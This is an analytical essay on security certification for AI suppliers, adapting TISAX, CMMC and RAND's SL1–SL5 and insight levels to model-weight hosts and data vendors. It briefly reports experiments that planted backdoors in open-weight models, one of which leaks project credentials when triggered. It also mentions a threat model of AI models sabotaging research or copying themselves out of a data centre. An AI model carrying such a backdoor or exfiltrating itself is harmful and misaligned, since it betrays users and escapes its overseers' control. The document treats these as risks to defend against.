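An AI scheme would probably also need a third kind of label, for integrity, since none of the twelve current TISAX labels covers integrity alone. A car maker may notice an altered drawing when the part doesn't fit, but altered training data may cause no such obvious problem.

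Judgements of harm also vary between buyers. Gleich says ENX can't publish a simple table converting classifications such as "confidential" or "secret" into protection needs, because car makers define those classifications differently. Five AI developers could likewise give similar documents five different ratings, and a data vendor serving all of them would have to meet the strictest. An AI scheme could reduce this problem by publishing worked examples, so that the most cautious developer doesn't set the level for the whole market by default.

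The harm a loss would cause also doesn't show who is likely to attack, so the same rating can cover quite different security problems. A data vendor's payment records for its experts and a frontier model's weights would both be rated "very high", because losing either could ruin the company that held them. But the payment records would attract a criminal gang, while a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to get the weights.

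### Levels based on the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and existing access behind an operation. Each capacity has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, and a system at that level could probably withstand those attackers. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has the measures for SL1 and SL2. The table below lists RAND's measures for SL1 to SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft, proposes measures for SL5.

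| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; a log of who uses sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops; hardware security keys; outside security reviews |
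| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult; approval by several people for sensitive actions; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, help from a state | Isolated storage for the weights; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
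| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public, several years, up to $1 billion | A network with no outside connection; only approved, signed code near the weights; two authorised people present at all times |

The definitions are slightly weaker than they appear in the table. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that can likely stop "most" standard operations by leading institutions, and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. A label that promised protection against the world's best attackers would therefore claim more than RAND's definitions support.

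RAND worked out the measures from a list of attacks. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. The experts rated how feasible each attack would be for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers then placed each defence in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for the attack it counters, and adjusted the results after further consultation. For example, eight attacks scored 1 for everyone up to criminal syndicates but higher for states, so a system needs specific defences against them only from SL4 up.

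The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. The judgements behind the upper levels, which a buyer would want for its most valuable weights, are therefore less certain. RAND also warns that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A buyer can use the definitions, but an assessor would need more precise requirements to audit against.

The choice between SL2 and SL3 may matter most in practice, because the SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer that accepted SL2 from a cloud host to save money would run the risk that one of the host's employees could take the weights.

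Some SL4 measures depend on the weights being too large to copy quickly over a slow connection. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and hardware limits outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes (10⁵ bytes) a second. An attacker who controlled the whole connection would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to copy the weights, which gives the defenders time to notice. These figures are invented, but RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabyte range and expects them to grow.

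RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect than data. Most people who work with a model never need to read the whole weights file, whereas training data often comes from public sources or commercial aggregators, so the developer doesn't fully control it. The study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. In TISAX terms, an SL3 label would therefore be a confidentiality label. It would be little evidence that the weights were safe from secret alteration, and no evidence that a data vendor could keep bad examples out of a dataset.

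### From levels to requirements an assessor can check

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes a standard list of 262 controls for SL3 to protect against 31 highly feasible attacks. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). RAND thinks organisations could introduce them gradually within six to twelve months.

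Suppliers with a CMMC status would already have done some of the work. CMMC Level 2 takes its requirements from NIST SP 800-171, and RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 includes those requirements or their equivalent. The benchmark also refers to the stricter measures of CMMC Level 3 as a future step. An AI scheme could accept the CMMC audit for the requirements that overlap, provided that the audited systems were the ones that would hold the weights.

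The SL5 Standard applies a similar method to the highest level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, wrote it with security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators, and published version 0.1 in March 2026. It is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, meaning it keeps the catalogue's wording and adds instructions for a particular use. It covers 43 controls in ten families, including access control, personnel security and supply chain risk.

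One of these controls requires two people to approve certain actions, which the NIST text lets each organisation choose. The overlay directs organisations to concentrate on operations involving the protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them, and at least one approver must have the highest of five internal clearances. An assessor could check these requirements much more easily than a general duty to restrict access.

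But an assessor couldn't award SL5 on the basis of this draft. Thiergart and colleagues limited it to measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings, chips with special security features and a process for vetting staff. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and construction can't wait for a finished standard. They postponed three other parts:

- Most of the controls that existing high-security standards already require, and that SL5 would need as well.
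- A mapping to Impact Level 6, the US defence department's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information.
- Measures specifically against AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues regard such models as a kind of insider, and expect many of the defences against states to work on them too.

A company could therefore satisfy all 43 controls and still lack basic protections.

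Unlike RAND's 2024 study, the SL5 Standard covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, so the security of data vendors matters too. Under the draft, a developer would hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated tools had screened it for malicious content and people had reviewed what the tools flagged. Thiergart and colleagues compare outside data to hardware components because both can carry an attack planted earlier in the supply chain. They also acknowledge that the best available screening can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker. A developer at SL5 would therefore depend on how well its vendors controlled who wrote and edited the data, which strengthens the case for an integrity label.

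### Instructions that reveal training methods

A data vendor usually doesn't see the weights, but it holds the instructions that the developer gives the vendor's experts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Its definition includes new methods of cleaning or selecting data, as well as training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. It excludes raw datasets.

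A developer's instructions can contain both kinds of material. For example, a document might tell chemists to write multi-step problems, grade each step separately and discard any problem that the developer's current model can solve. A competitor that obtained it would learn how the developer rewards its models and where the newest one is weak. Under this definition, the training method would count as an insight, but the finished chemistry problems would not. The instructions may therefore need a higher protection level than the data written from them.

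Insights are also much harder to contain than weights. At the limit of 100 kilobytes per second, a terabyte of weights would take 116 days to transfer, but a 20-page document would take about a second. An expert who has read the document can also describe it to someone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing insights, including through vendors with access to information. The experts at their workshop were most worried about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation.

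The resulting insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are based on the same five kinds of attacker. The first two add little to ordinary good practice, though at ISL2 teams begin to share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds monitoring for unusual behaviour, a ban on personal devices for AI research, and formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people. At ISL4 staff may work remotely only from approved, fixed locations, and at ISL5 they may not work remotely on the protected insights. ISL5 also restricts travel and may require people to live on site.

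These measures could be difficult for a vendor whose experts work at home on their own laptops. To reach ISL3, the vendor would probably have to supply the laptops or keep the work inside a controlled online environment. ISL4 and ISL5 would be incompatible with a business that recruits thousands of part-time specialists around the world. A developer whose instructions are sensitive enough to need those levels would do better to keep them in-house, or to split the project so that no outside expert sees enough to work out the method.

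The evidence for the insight levels is thinner than for the weight levels because it comes mainly from a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. At higher levels, they disagreed over whether the security was worth the lost productivity. The answer depends on how valuable the insight is.

A developer can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. They also point out that insights are valuable only for a limited time, since rivals may discover the same technique or a better one. A contract could allow a lower level for a set of instructions once the developer has published the method.

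### The attackers that developers already name

Some developers have already decided which attackers they want to stop, which could help them choose a level for their suppliers. In the EU, developers of the most capable models can sign the safety and security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories commit to a "security goal" that names the attackers their measures should stop. It must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects given what its models can do. The code has no numbered levels, so two signatories could set quite different goals. The code also exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

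Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate that research. A model's level therefore depends on the harm its capabilities could cause, while each level is defined by the kind of attacker it must stop.

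The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, set a security standard meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. It is close to RAND's SL3 but slightly weaker, because RAND's third category of attacker includes senior researchers with wide access. Anthropic called the standard "ASL-3", which is easy to confuse with SL3 but belongs to a different scale.

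A buyer's own security goal is a sensible starting point for what it requires of suppliers. RAND's benchmark for SL3 requires supply chain security that matches the organisation's own. If a developer aims to keep criminal syndicates away from its weights but its host can only stop opportunists, a syndicate would obviously attack the host. Requiring a much higher level from the host than from the developer would add little protection, because the attacker could target the developer instead.

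### Four assets compared

The table below applies TISAX's three protection needs to four assets that AI suppliers may handle. It is illustrative and does not come from any existing scheme. A developer with different products could reasonably disagree with several of the ratings.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier weights | **Very high.** Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and the thief can run it without restrictions | **Very high.** A hidden change could affect everyone who uses the model | **High.** Customers lose the service if the weights are out of reach, though the developer can restore a backup |
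| Openly released weights | **Normal at most.** Anyone may already have a copy | **High.** Altered copies can circulate under the original name | **Normal.** Users can usually download another copy |
| Expert-written training data | **High.** It shows which abilities the developer is building, and a rival could train on it | **Very high.** Altered examples may change the model's behaviour, and screening may miss them | **Normal.** A delay costs money, but the developer can keep copies of finished work |
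| Licensed public text | **Normal.** The text is public, although the selection may interest competitors | **High.** Outsiders may plant harmful passages before the supplier collects the text | **Normal.** The developer can usually obtain the text again |

Openly released weights are the best example of why the three columns should be separate. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, so a confidentiality label would be pointless for a company that distributes one. Integrity still matters, because someone can plant a backdoor in an open model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery did this to a model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the altered model ran inside a programming tool and its trigger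 appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

Ordinary tests of a model's behaviour may not reveal tampering. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to check a file's cryptographic signature before testing the model's behaviour. An integrity label for a distributor could require signed files and a record of each file's origin. A signature doesn't help if someone tampered with the model before the developer signed it, so closed weights and training data need protection before that point.

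The two kinds of data differ mainly in how much a developer relies on each example. Developers typically buy expert-written examples to teach a particular skill, so a few bad ones may matter more than a few bad pages in a huge collection of public text. The expert-written examples are therefore rated one step higher for integrity, though this is a matter of judgement. A developer that used a small, carefully chosen set of licensed text for the same purpose should probably give that text the same rating.

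Availability gets the lowest ratings because digital assets are easy to back up. The exception is the weights of a model in use. A training run might also deserve a high rating, since an interruption could leave very expensive computers idle. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that the European standards body ETSI has written requirements for both cases. A platform should keep services available in abnormal conditions and support recovery of training after a failure or attack. A cloud host could base an availability label on these requirements, though a data vendor would seldom need one.

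The buyer would then consider who is likely to attack. For closed weights, a very high need for confidentiality and the interest of foreign states would point to SL4 or SL5. For expert-written data, a high need for confidentiality and the interest of competitors would point to something like ISL3, since RAND puts industrial spies in the same category as criminal syndicates. The strictest tier in Section 1513 of the US defence act combines harm and attacker in a similar way.

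### If no supplier can reach the highest level

Critics could reasonably object that no supplier can meet SL5, the top level of such a scale. If they are right, a contract that requires SL5 would exclude every supplier, and awarding the label anyway would make it meaningless.

Much of the evidence supports the first half of this objection. Thiergart and colleagues don't expect developers to be ready before 2028. They identify gaps in current AI chips, and some of these chips rely on the host computer for protections they should provide themselves. They also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Their draft would limit how much data can leave the area holding the weights, and larger amounts would have to be moved on encrypted physical media. This could prevent developers from training one model across several sites, which some may want to do.

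RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about one type of supplier. It argues that companies could use proven technology to build a data centre today that runs finished models at SL5. The design relies on strict separation between systems and on devices that let data flow in only one direction. It also limits connectivity, keeps software fixed and tightly restricts who may enter, so the paper recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. The paper also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so its claim is still untested. Even if the claim is right, a host could reach SL5 only for a narrow service, and a developer would still need to train its models elsewhere.

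A scheme can deal with the exclusion problem by introducing its levels in stages. A developer might require SL2 when it signs a contract with a host and SL3 a year later, which fits RAND's estimate of six to twelve months for the SL3 controls. It could announce a later date for SL4 and define SL5 without requiring it yet. The EU code similarly lets signatories tighten their measures in stages as their models become more capable. Publishing the higher levels early would let a host that will need a shielded building in 2029 plan for it now.

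Introducing requirements in stages can penalise suppliers that comply early. When the defence department suspended the second phase of CMMC, suppliers that had already paid for audits had incurred costs that slower rivals avoided. Developers that announced dates for SL3 and SL4 would have to keep to them, or suppliers would learn to put off paying for audits.

An SL5 label could only confirm that a supplier had the required measures in place, because no assessor can stage a billion-dollar attack to see whether the supplier survives it. Attackers will also become more capable, so a list of measures that seems sufficient in 2026 may fall short by the time anyone can meet it. The label would be more accurate if it named the edition of the requirements and did not imply that the supplier would withstand an attack.

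A developer can withhold an asset until the supplier reaches the security level the asset needs. Outside evaluators already test models through an API without receiving the weights, and a developer could have its own staff write its most revealing data. A contract could list what the supplier may receive at SL2 and at SL3, and what stays with the developer for now.

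## What a maturity score measures and what it hides

The protection level determines which requirements a supplier must meet. TISAX rates how well the supplier meets them with a maturity score, based on how established and documented its security processes are. CMMC deducts points for each requirement the supplier fails. Neither score measures how well the supplier would resist an attack, and a supplier with a high score can still have a gap that would let a thief copy a model's weights.

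### The six maturity levels

The ISA, TISAX's catalogue of requirements, is a spreadsheet of questions, each with an objective and a list of requirements for achieving it. One question is how well the supplier secures users' access to its networks, systems and applications, and its objective is that only securely identified users can get in. The supplier rates itself from 0 to 5 on every question, and the assessor checks the ratings.

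The table paraphrases Gleich's descriptions in the ENX handbook. The last column is an invented example in which a host must close the accounts of departing employees so that they can no longer access a customer's model weights.

| Level | Name | What the supplier has | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | No process, a process that nobody follows, or one that can't achieve the objective | Former employees keep their accounts |
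| 1 | Performed | A process that seems to work, with little or no documentation | An administrator closes the accounts from memory |
| 2 | Managed | A working process, with documentation and evidence that staff carry it out | The administrator follows a written checklist and files a copy for each departure |
| 3 | Established | A standard process, linked to related processes, with evidence of use over an extended period | The personnel department's leaving procedure triggers the closure, and records go back a year |
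| 4 | Predictable | An established process that the supplier continually measures against set limits | The host tracks how long closures take and investigates if the average passes four hours |
| 5 | Optimizing | A predictable process, with staff or money dedicated to improving it | A team has the job of shortening the delay |

The scale partly reflects whether a control works, because a process that can't achieve its objective gets 0 even if it is thoroughly documented. But the higher levels mostly reflect documentation, links to other processes and measurement. In the example, the hosts at levels 2 and 5 both close the accounts, and the higher level only gives the buyer more confidence that the host will still be doing so next year.

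The objective also doesn't specify an attacker. A login process may keep out curious employees and still fail against a criminal group that steals an administrator's security key, and a buyer couldn't tell from the maturity level alone which attackers the host could stop. RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5) cover which attackers a supplier could stop, but they don't rate how well it runs its processes.

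### How the ratings become one score

The ISA sets a target of 3 for every question. A supplier usually needs to reach it on each one, though Gleich notes that a lower rating may be acceptable if the shortfall creates no relevant risk.

To calculate the overall score, the spreadsheet first cuts any rating above 3 back to 3. It then takes the average. If *m*₁ to *m*ₙ are the ratings on *n* questions, the result is:

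score = [min(*m*₁, 3) + min(*m*₂, 3) + … + min(*m*ₙ, 3)] / *n*

The maximum is 3.0 when every question applies to the supplier. A score more than 10% below the maximum (below 2.7 out of 3.0) makes the overall result "minor non-conform", and a score more than 30% below (below 2.1) makes it "major non-conform". A supplier with a minor result can hold a temporary label while it carries out an approved plan to fix the problems, but a major result blocks the label until the supplier has dealt with the cause.

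Gleich's March 2025 handbook explains these rules using version 5 of the ISA, which version 6 had already replaced. The rules probably also apply to version 6 and ISA2027. DQS's preliminary summary of ISA2027 describes 43 revised controls but no change to the maturity levels or limits. *ISA2027 Webinar Series and Redline Document available* (Magić, 2026) doesn't mention scoring either, but links to a document that marks every difference between version 6 and ISA2027. A supplier should check that document before relying on the old limits. Some requirements will also change from "should" to "must", so a process that scored 3 under version 6 might score lower under ISA2027 even if the scale stays the same.

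### A host with one serious gap

Suppose a company that hosts model weights answers 40 questions. It scores 3 or above on 37 and 2 on another two. On the last question, about limits on copying weights out of the data centre, it scores 0 because it has no such limits. An intruder who reached the storage system could therefore send the weights anywhere at full speed.

After the cutback, the ratings add up to (37 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 0) = 115. The score is 115/40 = 2.875, about 4% below 3.0 and well within the 10% limit, so the host looks nearly perfect on the average alone.

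The result would be even more misleading without the cutback. If ten of the 37 good ratings were 5 and the other 27 were 3, the total would be 135 and the average 3.375. The host would appear to exceed the target because high ratings for visitor procedures and staff training would offset the low rating for the missing limit on copying.

The cutback removes that surplus, but a zero still has little effect on the average. With 40 questions and a 3 on all the others, one zero lowers the score by only 2.5%. Four zeros would put the host exactly 10% below the maximum, which is still within the limit. With 100 questions, the host could have ten zeros and still be within it.

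TISAX deals with this by having the assessor also grade each failure to meet a requirement. A single major non-conformity makes the whole result "major non-conform", whatever the average. Gleich's examples include deficits that create critical risks to the security of confidential information. Allowing unlimited copying of a customer's frontier weights would almost certainly qualify, so the host would not get its label until it had dealt with the gap.

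The average still helps find widespread weakness. Suppose another host rates 2 on all 40 questions. Its controls work and it has documented them, but it hasn't linked them to one another or shown that they last. An assessor might not rate any single failure as major, but the host still fails because its score of 2.0 is a third below the maximum.

The rule about major non-conformities depends on the assessor recognising how serious a gap is. An assessor who mostly visits seat factories may not know why a slow outgoing connection matters for a one-terabyte file. It also helps if the catalogue includes a question about the control. If the ISA had no question about copying limits, the same host would have 115 points from 39 questions, and its score would rise to 2.95 with no change in its defences. The assessor could still raise the problem under a more general question, but the score would not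 indicate it.

CMMC has a gap of this kind. Kirsten Davies, the US defence department's chief information officer, said in September 2026 that the scheme did not address how to make a manufacturing line resilient to cyberattacks, although the department depends on its suppliers' factories. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

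A buyer may also see less detail than the assessor recorded, since the supplier chooses how much of the report to share. The report has five sections. The second gives the overall result and the number of findings, and the third summarises the results by chapter. Only the fourth gives ratings for individual questions, and only the fifth describes the findings in full. A developer that entrusts weights to a host should therefore have a contractual right to read at least the fourth section. With access to the fifth, it could also check how the assessor interpreted a rating below 3.

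### How CMMC counts points

Despite its name, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) does not rate maturity. The federal scoring rule, *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), allows three findings for each requirement: met, not met or not applicable. A supplier seeking Level 2, the level for controlled unclassified information, starts with 110 points, one for each requirement, and loses one to five points for each requirement it doesn't meet.

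| Points lost | Number of requirements | Effect if the supplier doesn't meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of controlled information |
| 3 | 14 | Specific and confined effect on security |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | Depends on how much of the control the supplier has in place |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect effect on security |
| No score possible | 1 | Without an up-to-date security plan, the assessor can't complete the assessment |

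The two requirements with variable deductions are multifactor authentication and encryption. A supplier that uses multifactor authentication only for administrators and remote users loses three points, and one that doesn't use it loses five. A supplier also loses three points if its encryption lacks the validation that federal standards require, and five if it has no encryption. Because the deductions add up to far more than 110, a supplier with a security plan and nothing else would score −203.

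A supplier that falls short of 110 can still get "conditional" status, and the department can award it a contract on that basis. eCFR sets three conditions for Level 2:

- The score must be at least 80% of the maximum, which is 88 points.
- Each requirement left open must be worth only one point. The exception is encryption that the supplier uses but that lacks the federal validation, which costs three.
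- The supplier can't leave open any of six named requirements. They cover connections to outside systems, information posted in public, the security plan, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, and control of physical access.

The supplier then has 180 days to close the gaps and pass a second assessment of those requirements. If it misses the deadline, the status expires, and the department can use its ordinary remedies under the contract.

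Under these conditions, a supplier that scores 105 because of a single five-point gap can't win a contract, but a supplier that scores 88 because of 22 permitted one-point gaps can. This seems right for a scheme meant to prevent theft, since a thief may need only one way in. A supplier must fully meet 63 of the 110 requirements to get even conditional status, and the minimum score only limits how much of the other 47 it may postpone.

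Level 3 relies less on points and more on fixed conditions. A supplier needs a perfect Level 2 score before it can start the assessment. Each of the 24 additional requirements is worth one point, and a supplier must score at least 20 to get conditional status. It must also meet seven specific requirements, including a security operations centre and a plan for supply chain risks.

A perfect CMMC score can hide weaknesses. A requirement counts as met if the supplier describes a permanent exception to it in its security plan. A requirement with a temporary deficiency also counts as met if the supplier has a plan to correct the deficiency and can show progress. Both rules are sensible, since an old machine may be unable to run modern security software, and every company has something under repair. But a buyer who sees only "110 out of 110" doesn't learn about the exceptions or deficiencies.

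The score may also be wrong, particularly while CMMC's outside audits are suspended, which leaves most suppliers to score themselves. In November 2026 the US Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with two related defence contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government accused them of submitting inaccurate assessments and of having no proper security plans for much of the period from 2018 to 2024. The companies settled these allegations, and the government did not identify a resulting cyberattack.

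### Judgement or fixed rules

Under TISAX, the host with no copying limit fails because an assessor judges the gap critical. If CMMC had a five-point requirement for copying limits, the host would fail regardless of the assessor's judgment.

Fixed rules are more predictable than an assessor's discretion, because the supplier knows before the audit which gaps will lose it the contract. It also has less reason to look for a lenient assessor. However, fixed rules only cover dangers that their writers foresaw. An assessor with discretion can fail a supplier for something the catalogue doesn't mention in detail, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server. Because AI systems change quickly, an AI scheme should probably have a short list of fixed requirements and let the assessor add to it when a supplier's setup creates a critical risk.

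### Why process maturity is worth measuring

An AI scheme should check a supplier's processes as well as whether its defences are in place, because defences need maintenance and a supplier with poor processes may lose them without noticing.

Suppose the host in the example installs a device that limits outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes a second. Six months later, an engineer raises the limit to move a large dataset before a deadline and forgets to lower it. If the host's process is at level 1, the limit may stay raised until somebody notices. At level 3, a standard procedure for changes would record who raised the limit and when to restore it. At level 4, the host would also measure outgoing traffic continually and investigate anything above 100 kilobytes a second.

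The ISA's target of 3 may be too low for a control this important. Because the calculation cuts higher ratings back to the target, exceeding it doesn't improve a supplier's score. The spreadsheet already stores a separate target for each question, although every target is currently 3. An AI catalogue could therefore set a target of 4 for copying limits and a few similar controls and leave the rest at 3. The calculation would then cut each rating back to its own target.

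Process ratings can put small suppliers at a disadvantage. A five-person firm that writes training data might keep everything on one locked-down system and know exactly who has used it, yet rate only 1 because nobody has written the procedure down. A much larger vendor with full documentation and thousands of remote workers could rate 3 and be easier to steal from. Gleich explains that the ISA's requirements assume a fictional average company, and that the assessor has to weigh the objective against what the supplier does. An assessor can therefore accept simpler arrangements from a small firm, but probably not a complete lack of documentation, because the firm's security would then depend on one or two people staying.

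### What a score for AI suppliers would need

A scheme for AI suppliers could draw on both models by keeping the maturity score with its cutback and adding a list of essential requirements that a supplier must meet whatever its average score. A requirement should go on the list if failing it would, by itself, let the attacker named in the security level take or alter the asset. For a company that hosts model weights, the list might include limits on copying and a rule that no single employee can export the weights. For a data vendor, it might include a record of who wrote and changed each example.

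The list of essential requirements should be short. If it contained half the catalogue, few suppliers could pass in the early years, and buyers in a hurry would grant exceptions. The federal CMMC rule partly addresses this by letting suppliers postpone the less important requirements for 180 days. An AI scheme could do the same, provided the buyer withheld its most valuable assets until the supplier had met every essential requirement.

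The scheme would also need penetration tests, in which specialists simulate an attack by trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. To test a host, the buyer could place a dummy file the same size as the weights in the same storage and ask the testers to get it out. The testers' time, skills and starting access would match the security level. At SL3, for example, which has to protect against insiders, one tester might play an employee with a valid account. The testers would report how far they got and how long the host took to notice. To test a data vendor, they could try to insert altered examples into a dataset without leaving a trace.

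McGraw writes in *AI penetration testing cannot replace independent cybersecurity assurance* that the suspension of CMMC's outside audits has revived the question of whether automated tests by AI could be a faster and cheaper alternative. He concludes that they can't replace independent assurance, and this seems correct. A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt shows only that those testers didn't find a way in with the time and tools they had. A failed attempt also gives little information about whether the host will close a departing employee's account next month.

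Process ratings and attack tests can therefore disagree. Suppose one host scores 3.0 for maturity, but testers copy the dummy file within two days. Another scores 2.6, and testers still haven't copied the file after four weeks. Averaging the two results would make the hosts look similar, although their problems are different. The first has well-run processes that don't stop the attack, so it shouldn't receive any weights until it has fixed the weakness and passed a new test. The second host's defences held but may not last. It could receive a temporary label and a deadline for improving its processes, as TISAX allows for a score between 2.1 and 2.7, provided that the assessor found no major non-conformity.

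The report to the buyer should therefore show the maturity score, the essential requirements and the test result separately. A successful theft of the dummy file should count as a major non-conformity, so that the host fails regardless of its score.

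## How the audit is done and who checks the auditor

Under TISAX, the buyer's protection need determines how much the assessor checks. The assessor may do little more than read documents and interview a security manager by video, or it may visit the supplier and question staff without warning. Someone also has to check the assessor, because the supplier chooses and pays it.

### Three levels of checking

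TISAX has three assessment levels, which set how thoroughly the assessor checks. Gleich roughly estimates how many days an assessor would bill to an average small company with one site.

| Assessment level | What the assessor does | Use in TISAX | Days billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that the supplier has completed a self-assessment, without judging the content | None, because the result earns little trust | No estimate |
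| 2 | Checks whether the self-assessment is plausible, looks at evidence, and interviews the person in charge of security, usually by video | High protection needs | 3.5 to 4 |
| 3 | Verifies all the applicable requirements through documents, interviews and observation on site | Very high protection needs | 5 to 6 |

If a host says that two people must approve any export of model weights, the assessor at level 2 might read the written procedure and look at a completed approval form. At level 3, the assessor could watch an engineer try to export a file alone. The assessor could then ask someone who wasn't on the interview list what the team does when an export is urgent, because staff can't easily rehearse for an interview they don't expect.

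TISAX also allows an intermediate method, sometimes called level 2.5, in which the assessor verifies the requirements fully but remotely. It formally counts as level 2, and buyers can't see that the supplier did more. But a supplier that later needs level 3 only has to add the on-site part, whereas one that had an ordinary level 2 check has to start almost from the beginning.

Level 3 isn't always harder for the supplier. A remote assessor needs precise documents, while an assessor on site can often accept a demonstration and basic documentation. Gleich notes that smaller companies in particular sometimes choose level 3 for this reason. It could also suit a five-person firm that writes training data on one locked-down system, since its security is easier to show than to describe.

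A serious audit of a weights host would probably take weeks, longer than the estimates above. If a TISAX audit covers about 40 questions in five or six eight-hour days, the auditor has 60 to 72 minutes for each question, including preparation and the report. At that pace, RAND's 262 controls for SL3 would take 33 to 39 days. This is a rough guide, because a large host has more than one site and some of RAND's controls need technical tests.

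### From findings to a label

The assessor presents its findings in a closing meeting at the end of the first assessment and then sends the supplier a draft report. The supplier can object if it thinks the assessor has misunderstood something. TISAX has four grades of finding:

- A **major non-conformity** creates a significant immediate risk, or casts doubt on whether the supplier's security management works at all.
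- A **minor non-conformity** does neither. Isolated mistakes are typical.
- An **observation** is a departure from the requirements, or from the supplier's own policies, that could become a risk later.
- **Room for improvement** covers anything else that the supplier could obviously do better.

The supplier must correct every non-conformity, and it writes a corrective action plan that gives a cause, a remedy and a date for each one. If a non-conformity creates a critical risk, the supplier also needs a temporary safeguard until the permanent fix is finished. A fix that takes more than three months needs a justification, and one that takes more than six needs evidence that nobody could do it faster. No fix may take longer than nine months from the closing meeting.

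Until the assessor approves the plan, even a minor non-conformity makes the overall result "major non-conform". Approval can change the result to "minor non-conform" and give the supplier a temporary label, which lasts as long as the slowest fix. In Gleich's example, a company needs two months to review a policy and eight to build a new outer wall, because the municipality has to approve the wall. Its temporary label therefore lasts eight months.

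The assessor then does a follow-up assessment, by video if that is enough. The supplier can have as many follow-ups as it needs within the nine months, but if it misses the deadline, it has to have a new initial assessment.

Temporary labels help a buyer that needs a supplier quickly, but nine months is a long time to leave a gap in the security of frontier weights. An AI scheme could keep the nine-month limit for paperwork and set a much shorter one for controls that stop theft. The buyer should also be able to see that a label is temporary and which safeguard is in place in the meantime.

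### What an auditor of weights or data would inspect

Many of the checks in the Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for model providers would also suit a cloud host or a data vendor.

Under the guidelines, for example, auditors collect a list of all the people and automated systems that can change a model, including its weights and training data. They then compare the list with the company's identity system and login records, and examine the script that generated the list, because a list that looks complete may omit a forgotten account. Finally, they test whether someone without permission can start retraining the model.

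This check focuses on who can change a model, which mainly protects its integrity. A thief only needs to read the weights, so an assessor for a confidentiality label would also need a list of everyone who can copy the file. The table below lists four other kinds of evidence. Its last column is a proposal and doesn't come from the guidelines.

| Evidence | What the guidelines direct auditors to check | What an AI label could add |
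|---|---|---|
| Outbound data | Rules that recognise model files and training data, a process for legitimate large exports, and logs of exceptions | An attempt to send out a dummy file, to measure how fast data can leave |
| Encryption keys | One purpose for each key, no keys written into code, and logs from creation to destruction | A test of whether any single employee can obtain the key that unlocks the weights |
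| Annotators' devices | Security terms in vendors' contracts, continuous monitoring of their devices, and prompt notice of incidents | Inspection of a random sample of the laptops that experts use, including personal ones |
| Deletion records | A schedule for keeping data, deletion duties in contracts with data providers, and deletion logs | A search for leftover copies in backups, messaging tools and subcontractors' accounts |

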